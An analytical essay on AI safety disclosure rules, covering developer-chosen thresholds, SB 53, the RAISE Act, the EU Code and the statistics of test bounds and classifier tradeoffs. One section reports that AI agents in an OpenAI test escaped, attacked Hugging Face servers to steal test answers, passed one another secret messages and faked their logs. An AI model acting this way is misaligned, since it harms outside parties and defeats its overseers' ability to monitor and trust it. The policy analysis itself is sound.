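# Designing AI safety disclosures so that flattering parameter choices carry a cost

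## What is a flattering parameter choice, and what could make it costly?

AI companies report on the safety of their systems with failure rates, test scores, and statements that a model stays below some level of danger. Nearly all of these depend on settings the company chose, such as how bad a failure must be to count or how many attempts the testers made. A company can therefore improve its reported results by changing the settings without changing the system. One remedy is to design the disclosure so that a flattering setting makes another published number worse, costs the company money, or causes it to lose permission to release the system. This idea has no settled name. Statisticians, accountants, bank regulators and contract theorists have each worked on part of it, mostly without AI in mind, and AI researchers took it up in 2025 and 2026.

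In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. Before release, it tests the agent on 1,000 simulated requests and calculates what each mistake would have cost the shop. The agent gets 40 requests wrong. Twenty-five of the mistakes would have cost €40 each, ten €500 each, four €6,000 each, and one, in which the agent refunds an entire wholesale account, €60,000. The company wants to tell customers that it found "no serious failures above our threshold", and it can choose any threshold. It would have to report five serious failures at a threshold of €1,000 and one at €10,000. At €100,000 there would be none, so the claim would be true even though the agent hasn't changed.

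Now suppose that customers insist on a second figure, the total cost of the mistakes that the company did not count as serious.

| Threshold for "serious" | Serious failures | Cost of all other failures |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 5 | €6,000 |
| €10,000 | 1 | €30,000 |
| €100,000 | 0 | €90,000 |

The forty mistakes cost €90,000 in total, whatever threshold *t* the company chooses. *N*(*t*) is the number of mistakes that cost more than *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the total cost of the rest. Raising *t* can never increase *N* or decrease *S*. The company can still set *t* at €100,000 and report no mistakes above it, but alongside the zero count it must then report €90,000 of damage that it treats as minor, which is €90 for every request the agent handled.

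The threshold here is a declared parameter, meaning a threshold, tolerance, confidence level or convention that the developer chooses and that affects a reported figure. Setting it at €100,000 is a flattering choice because it makes the developer look safer without changing the system. The right-hand column is a coupled quantity, a second reported number that gets worse when the developer sets the parameter more favourably. The developer makes the disclosure, and the receiver is whoever relies on it, such as a regulator, a buyer or the public.

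Some declared parameters are scoring rules rather than numbers. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which makes the model look more capable of harm. The flattering choice would have been to count them as failures. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that nothing compelled the company to present this as a choice.

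Two more terms come from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules under which self-interested people produce a result the rule-maker wants. A party's type is what it privately knows, in this case how likely its system is to fail. A rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is the reporter's best choice. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for that year's economics prize, explains the revelation principle, which says that any outcome an indirect scheme reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by asking parties for their types directly, under rules that make honesty their best choice. Suppose that under some elaborate questionnaire a developer with a 1% failure risk prefers to give answer A, and one with a 10% risk prefers answer B. The regulator could instead ask for the risk directly and promise to treat anyone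 who reports 1% as if it had answered A and anyone who reports 10% as if it had answered B. The 1% developer preferred A to B before, so it now does best by telling the truth, and the same goes for the 10% developer. A regulator therefore gains nothing from ingenious wording alone and has to find consequences that make honesty the developer's best choice.

### Arithmetic, commitment and payment

In the refund example, the developer computes both numbers from the same thousand tests, so it cannot make one look better without making the other look worse. The receiver can see this tradeoff at once, without waiting for an accident or going to court. But if customers read only the middle column, the worse number won't deter the developer, who will choose €100,000 every time.

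A developer can also commit to a parameter before it knows the results. If the refund company publishes its threshold on Monday and runs the tests on Tuesday, it can no longer move the threshold to just above its worst mistake. The AI developer Anthropic did something similar in trials of how much its models help people towards a biological weapon. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had preregistered a threshold of two times uplift, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Readers would have been suspicious if Anthropic had chosen the threshold afterwards. The result is still uncertain, because the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, and Anterola and colleagues warn that movements of this size may be noise. Committing in advance also doesn't rule out an unreasonable threshold, since €1 million announced on Monday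 is just as binding as €10,000 and much easier to meet.

With payment, by contrast, the developer gains or loses something, such as a score, a fine or a licence, depending on what happens after it reports. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on the sender's own payoff. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents whose reports help decide how much autonomy they get, distinguishes its model from cheap talk because a rule scores each report against the outcome. Of the three sources, only payment can make a developer regret a threshold that was lenient from the start, regardless of who reads the disclosure. It also has the most demanding requirements, because somebody has to observe the outcome and trace it back to the report. For some of the gravest risks, there are no outcomes to observe. Anterola and colleagues put the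 modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so there is no record against which to score a forecast of them.

### Why the regulator might fix the number instead

The regulator could avoid all this trouble by writing €1,000 into the rule. At present, AI developers mostly set such limits alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' published safety policies, gave one of them 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues argue for common limits because company-set thresholds are hard to compare and audit. A company with a weak threshold can therefore claim to keep much the same promises as its rivals, which puts pressure on those rivals to weaken theirs. They propose a shared minimum, measured the same way for every company, and any company may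 adopt something stricter.

Their own attempt shows how much a regulator must know to do this well. For AI that automates AI research, they set a usable floor of a model that makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, using their own illustrative estimates for each value. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence does not yet support any number.

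Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, object to fixed rules for AI on more general grounds. They argue that regulators know less than developers, and that the technology takes too many forms and changes too fast. In their example, a ban on racial variables does little if a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes. They prefer to require firms to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. But they accept standard performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted car brakes. That seems a fairly good place to draw the line, because a fixed number suits cases where the regulator knows what good performance is and the products are similar.

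Where the developer knows much more, economics offers a reason to let it choose, provided that each option has its own drawback. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a regulator that pays a monopolist without knowing how cheaply it could produce. In their model, as described in the Academy's *Jean Tirole* (2014), the regulator sees the final cost but cannot tell how much of it comes from the firm's circumstances and how much from slack management. The solution is to let the firm pick from a menu of contracts. The Academy's *Market power and regulation* (2014) explains that a firm whose costs are high and hard to change picks a contract that reimburses most of them, while a firm that can save money picks one with less reimbursement and a higher price, and keeps the savings. Each firm reveals its type by choosing in its own interest, whereas a single compromise contract would give needless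 profits to the firm that can easily cut its costs.

The same reasoning applies to safety, as an invented example shows. A regulator faces two developers that it cannot tell apart. One has a system with a 1% chance of a serious accident in its first year, and the other has a system with a 10% chance. The regulator offers a restricted licence, worth €4 million to either developer, and a full licence, worth €10 million, whose holder must pay €100 million if the accident happens. The safer developer expects 10 − 0.01 × 100 = €9 million from the full licence, so it takes that one. The riskier developer expects 10 − 0.10 × 100 = €0 from the full licence, so it takes the restricted one. The regulator can now tell which developer has which risk without having asked. With a single licence for both, it would have had to hold back a fairly safe product or let a dangerous one out.

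The menu fails if nobody can collect the €100 million. If the riskier developer owns only €50 million, its expected gain from the full licence is 10 − 0.10 × 50 = €5 million. That is more than the €4 million on offer for the restricted licence, so it applies for full release. Limited liability causes this problem, since a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A subtler problem arises when the regulator can revise its terms every year. Laffont and Tirole found that a firm may hold back under one contract because it expects good performance to bring harsher terms in the next. A developer that declares a strict limit and meets it easily has the same reason to worry.

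### Why declaring a choice does not make it costly

A developer can state its threshold openly and still leave the receiver unable to tell whether it is careful. Suppose the refund company writes in a footnote that "serious" means above €100,000. If that footnote benefits careful and careless developers alike and has no downside for either, both will write it, and the receiver can't use it to tell them apart. In theory, a sceptical receiver would assume the worst about everything left out, which would force good developers to say more, but real receivers are less sceptical. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

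Proposals for AI differ in how much they would require beyond declaration. Martino Lena wants a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, so that outsiders can contest them, but would leave the calls to the companies. The list would be useful to critics, but developers could ignore the criticism. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development would halt if the justifications were inadequate, which would penalize developers for bad assumptions.

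For a coupled quantity to make a flattering choice costly, four conditions have to hold:

1. The developer reports the second number. If it may leave out the €90,000, the table does no work.
2. Somebody other than the developer can check that number, for example by rerunning the tests or reading the logs.
3. The receiver cares about it enough to act on it, by refusing to buy or refusing a licence.
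4. The developer cannot improve it by another free choice. The refund company estimated the cost of each mistake itself. If it decides that the shop would have recovered most of the wholesale refund, and enters €9,000 in place of €60,000, then a threshold of €10,000 yields no serious failures and the cost of the rest falls from €90,000 to €39,000.

Company pensions provide a real test of these conditions. A firm that promises its staff a pension holds assets to pay for it, and US accounting rules have let the firm subtract the return it *expects* on those assets from its pension expense. On assets of a billion dollars, assuming a return of 8% instead of 7% adds ten million dollars to a year's reported profit before tax. The rate is a declared parameter, and firms have tended to set it high. During the boom of the 1990s, they reported the actual value of their pension assets in the footnotes,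 but Coronado and Sharpe (2003) found in *Did Pension Plan Accounting Contribute to a Stock Market Bubble?* that share prices did not reflect it. Coronado, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Footnotes Aren't Enough* that investors kept misvaluing pensions after the problem had become well known, so the third condition failed even though anyone could read the number.

A US rule of 2003 then required firms to publish how their pension funds were divided among shares, bonds, property and other assets. The asset mix became a coupled quantity, because a high expected return looks odd for a fund full of bonds. *Economic Consequences of Mandated Accounting Disclosures* (Chuk, 2013) found that firms with inflated assumptions lowered them, moved money into riskier assets, or did both. The move into riskier assets is a drawback, because it lets a firm defend a high assumption by making its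 fund less safe.

Two later rules allow a closer comparison. In 2008 the US standard-setter asked for a finer breakdown of the assets but still let firms choose the expected return. In 2011 the international standard-setter asked for almost the same breakdown and replaced the expected return with a high-grade bond rate. *Standards or incentives* (Anantharaman and Chuk, 2017) followed matched American and Canadian firms through both changes, using each country as the comparison group for the other. Both groups listed more categories. The American firms gave many of them labels such as "mutual funds", from which readers couldn't judge the risk, while the Canadian firms, under the international rule, labelled more of their assets informatively because they no longer had an inflated return to protect. The American rule fell short on the second and fourth conditions because it let firms choose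 the labels. The comparison is good evidence for fixing a parameter when a sensible value exists, as the bond rate did here, but it doesn't show how well the American rule would have worked if it had also prescribed the labels.

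## What do current AI safety disclosures leave to the developer's choice?

Three laws require the largest AI developers to explain how they handle severe risks: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act, which most of the relevant developers follow by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. All three mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable and which test results should count as a warning.

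### What the rules require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires such a company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

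The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The statute sets neither a probability at which a risk becomes material nor a test score that marks a model as dangerous. Instead, developers must describe their own thresholds in their frameworks. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

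The company also has some choice over when it reports. It must send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, or follow another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and leaves the same thresholds to developers. It is a little stricter in that developers must describe their methods "in detail" and a state office must agree to any alternative reporting schedule. The state is already preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026. The office that will supervise developers has also opened registration.

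In Europe, developers send the framework to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice calls for developers to justify the criteria by which they accept a level of risk, and neither American law does this. Martino Lena points out that the Code still lets them decide what an adequate justification is and how much to justify. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require safety measures, fine a developer or have a model withdrawn. The AI Act Service Desk's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

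| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a justification to the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global annual turnover |

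### How developers have filled the gap

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. It scores each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

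One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Google DeepMind's capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but its framework doesn't define "heightened" or "severe".

xAI was more specific than most. For attacks by cyberterrorists on critical infrastructure, and for weapons of mass destruction, it drew the line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Readers can at least compare this with other figures. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose that a model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed 80 people and did $200 million of damage. California would class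 the harm as catastrophic, but it would fall below xAI's line and far below OpenAI's.

Even xAI's figure doesn't fully specify a risk tolerance, because it gives the size of the harm without the chance of it that xAI would accept. Suppose two developers both adopt the hundred-death threshold. One will release a model if the yearly chance of such an event is below 1 in 10,000, and the other if it is below 1 in 20. If the event kills exactly a hundred people, the first developer accepts up to 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second up to 0.05 × 100 = 5. Both could publish the same statement even though the second tolerates five hundred times as much risk.

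In an earlier scoring, from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance and gave four rivals between 3% and 24%. xAI then replaced its draft framework with a final one, so at least some of the fall to 13% may reflect a change in the document.

The capability thresholds are also vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception, since one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company stated a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts it would allow to succeed.

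Some thresholds also depended on what rivals did. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. That may be true of any one company, but if they all reason this way, they can all end up accepting as much risk as the least careful developer does.

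The scores measure how much a company declares and are a poor guide to how strict it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by defining a clear threshold and setting it far too high. They also graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and some of those documents have since changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version they had read. The finding about probability seems more robust than the rankings because it depends only on whether a document gives a number.

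### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw and reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. But an official from that office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

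The statutory definition makes that conclusion understandable. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the minimum of 50 people or $1 billion again applies. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion meets none of these conditions, even if hundreds of agents have escaped.

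The last part of the definition comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and faked logs seem to be an example. However, the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but it was a test of hacking, not of deceiving OpenAI, so it is arguable whether the first condition was met. The developer is the first to judge whether the second is met, because it decides whether to send a report. Mission Local quotes the official's conclusion but not the reasoning, so it is unclear which condition settled the matter.

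The public learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to disclose it and to admit outside investigators on limited terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigation period is a declared parameter like any other, and shortening it can reduce the number of incidents found but cannot increase it.

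New York's law shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses the same definition of an incident, so a developer could have chosen not to report there either. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, the European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

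GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would work somewhat like the right-hand column in the refund example. A developer that decided an event was not critical would have to list it as a near miss, so a narrow reading of "critical" would make the list of near misses longer. Without a firm definition of a near miss, however, the developer could still keep the event off both lists.

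A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. That is reasonable, since an office that receives every minor alert may overlook the serious ones. But the law's definition also excluded an event that the state's Attorney General thought serious enough to investigate.

### The case for discretion

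The main argument for letting developers choose is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons, while public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that is changing so fast.

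The framework scores partly support this argument. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that the methods themselves are immature. It would have scored 75% on governance, where the actual median was 20%. A company doesn't need new science to appoint an executive risk officer or involve its internal auditors, so not knowing how is a weak excuse for a low governance score.

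Uncertainty about the risk is also a weak excuse for leaving out the tolerance, the highest risk the developer will accept. A developer unsure whether the yearly risk of an accident is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can still declare that it won't release a model above 1 in 1,000, and then explain how it dealt with the uncertainty. Developers know better than anyone how their models behave, which helps them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should have to accept.

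Martino Lena makes a related point about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to act as intended). OpenAI added that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better measurements would help show how much monitorability had been lost, but not how much loss is acceptable.

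Martino Lena proposes a public list of judgement calls, organised as a taxonomy that the AI Office would own. It could follow the stages in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each developer would place its decisions in the taxonomy and give the principles behind them, and would no longer choose which decisions to mention. The Office could then see which positions were common and which companies regularly departed from them. This would make an unusually lenient choice easier to spot, but would help much less if every company had made the same lenient choice.

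*Trust but Verify* also lists questions California has yet to settle, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters because if the state accepts "meaningful uplift" as a threshold, there will be little to verify. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since passed laws on outside auditors, but they don't require developers to hire one.

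### Whether a lenient choice costs anything

Neither American statute penalizes a developer for choosing a lenient threshold. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that openly states a lenient threshold has not said anything false. Both also require a developer to justify material changes to its framework, but the developer may choose a lenient threshold at the outset. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

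The penalties may even favour vague promises. Both states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. One company might promise not to release a model that makes novices more than 1.5 times as successful at a dangerous task, while another promises to withhold any model that gives "meaningful uplift". If both find that their models make novices 1.8 times as successful and release them anyway, the first has broken a promise that a court can check and could owe $1 million, while the second can argue that 1.8 isn't meaningful. The more precise company is therefore more exposed to a fine, although the fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply to a developer.

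Europe comes closest to penalizing developers for lenient risk criteria. If the AI Office finds a developer's criteria for acceptable risk inadequate, it can demand safety measures or restrict the model, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a $20 billion turnover. But the cost depends on the Office's judgement in each case. The Code as Martino Lena describes it has no second figure that automatically gets worse as the criteria loosen, and a developer can't calculate in advance what a more lenient threshold would cost.

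California may move towards fixed limits instead. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the state rather than companies set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would probably need a new statute to make these recommendations binding, because legislators removed a rulemaking power for the Attorney General from SB 53 before passing it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's supervising office, by contrast, can adopt rules that add reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use them to ask for a coupled quantity, such as a count of the incidents that a developer judged too minor to report.

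## Which parameter choices already worsen another number?

The statistics of testing already tie some declared parameters to another number, so nobody has to invent one. For example, a developer that claims greater confidence in the same test results must report a worse bound on its failure rate.

### Confidence and the bound on failures

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails once in 2,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 61% of the time. So the developer can only report an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still give the system a reasonable chance of passing every test.

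If the system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer picks a small probability α, such as 5%, and rules out every *p* for which a clean run would be less likely than α. The largest *p* that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, which gives

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The confidence level is 1 − α, and the developer chooses it.

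| Confidence level | Upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16% |
| 95% | 0.30% |
| 99% | 0.46% |
| 99.9% | 0.69% |

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its developer can report a failure rate of at most 0.16% with 80% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises that upper bound to almost 0.7%. The developer can improve both numbers only by running more tests, and would need nearly 1,900 without a failure to report 0.16% at 95% confidence.

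For large *n* the bound is close to ln(1/α)/*n*, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) simplifies to 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Doctors have long used this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the matching sample sizes of 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Although this method is practical for common failures, very rare ones require too many trials, since a bound of one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

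The developer can still escape the tradeoff, most simply by reporting "no failures" without the bound. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass–fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

Another way is to throw away a batch of tests that contained a failure and start again. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 1,000, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), produce bounds that hold no matter when the tester stops. These bounds are somewhat wider, and they don't help if the tester hides the earlier batches. The bound also covers only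 the kind of request tested, so a developer that picks easy requests gets a good bound at any confidence level.

### False alarms and misses

Many developers run a second program, called a classifier, that scores how harmful each conversation with their model looks and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless conversations but lets more harmful ones through. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations, a low threshold might block 300 harmless conversations and miss two harmful ones, while a high threshold might block ten and miss twenty. A company that chose the high threshold could truthfully advertise that it blocks only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but it would also miss a fifth of the harmful ones.

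*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both jailbreaks caught and false alarms for a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the system cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

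The amount of compute a classifier uses belongs in the report because a developer can often reduce both kinds of error by using a bigger classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to fool. Without this third number, a reader couldn't tell whether lower error rates came from a better design or from more compute.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on all three measures. A "serious break" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of the target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

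| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less compute than the two-classifier design above it and has fewer serious breaks, but it refuses more harmless traffic, so some of its extra robustness may come from a stricter threshold. Without the refusal rates in the last column, the final system would simply look better.

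The fall in cost is convincingly large. The differences in robustness are much less certain, because testers found only one serious break in the final system in about 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. A coupled quantity needs its own margin of error, because otherwise a developer can benefit from a lucky test.

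### When the two numbers do not belong together

A pair of numbers constrains the developer only if both come from the same system, tested on comparable data at the same threshold. The first Constitutional Classifiers paper also reports that attackers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all the dangerous questions. However, they were attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, but those attackers never tested it. Quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38 points therefore combines results from two different systems.

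Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that these were different versions. It also reports that one participant found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public demonstration of the company's classifiers.

Mismatched baselines cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper as the baseline. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the previous generation. The smaller drop is the better one for judging how refusals and robustness changed together, because the 0.073% goes with the 0.0187 breaks per thousand queries.

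An average over all traffic can also hide which users get the most false alarms. Sharma and colleagues noticed that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions, which are a small share of traffic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the testing company Vals AI measured a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A developer could make its classifier much stricter on these subjects while barely changing the overall refusal rate, so the report should give the rate for each affected field.

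Paired figures also go out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The model kept its name, but any biology refusal and jailbreak figures from before the change no longer described the product. The developer would have to measure both again, since loosening a filter may let more harmful answers through.

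### Null results

Developers often report finding no significant effect, for example that novices with access to a model planned a dangerous task no better than novices without it. The significance level is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% favors a developer that hopes to find no effect, because evidence of harm must then be much stronger to count, even though the lower level sounds more rigorous.

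The coupled quantity is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the test would have had a good chance of finding, by convention 80%. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds *z* standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance if the test were repeated. In the usual two-sided test, *z* is 1.96 at the 5% level, 2.58 at 1% and 3.29 at 0.1%. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

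minimum detectable effect = (*z* + 0.84) × standard error.

An invented trial has 50 novices in each group, marked out of 100, and their marks have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 20 × √(2/50) = 4 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 11.2 points at the 5% significance level, 13.7 at 1% and 16.5 at 0.1%. A developer that reports "no effect" at the 0.1% level must then add that it could easily have missed a 15-point improvement. The receiver should fix the chance of detection at 80%, because a developer could otherwise lower it to 50% and report a smaller detectable effect without testing more people.

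Anthropic reported in a 2025 post that its classifier raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations (an assumed figure), and the two rates came from separate samples of that size, the smallest rise the test could reliably detect at the 5% level would be about 0.56 points. The lack of significance is therefore weak reassurance, and a 0.38-point rise would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations. Anthropic did publish the size of the rise, which is more useful to readers than whether it was significant.

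### Before and after safeguards

A developer that tests a model with its safeguards on can underestimate the model's capabilities, because a model capable of explaining how to make a weapon will score badly if it refuses to answer. Anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the model then gets the full capability. But if the developer tests only the model without safeguards, nobody learns whether the safeguards work.

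Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely published both kinds of evaluation. Google evaluated Gemini 1.5 only with mitigations, Anthropic evaluated only a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5, and OpenAI evaluated o1 both with and without mitigations. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice included a request to compare the two kinds of evaluation.

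In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers tried a rough version. They had no access to unguarded models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote those questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, so they would have looked equally dangerous on knowledge alone. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%.

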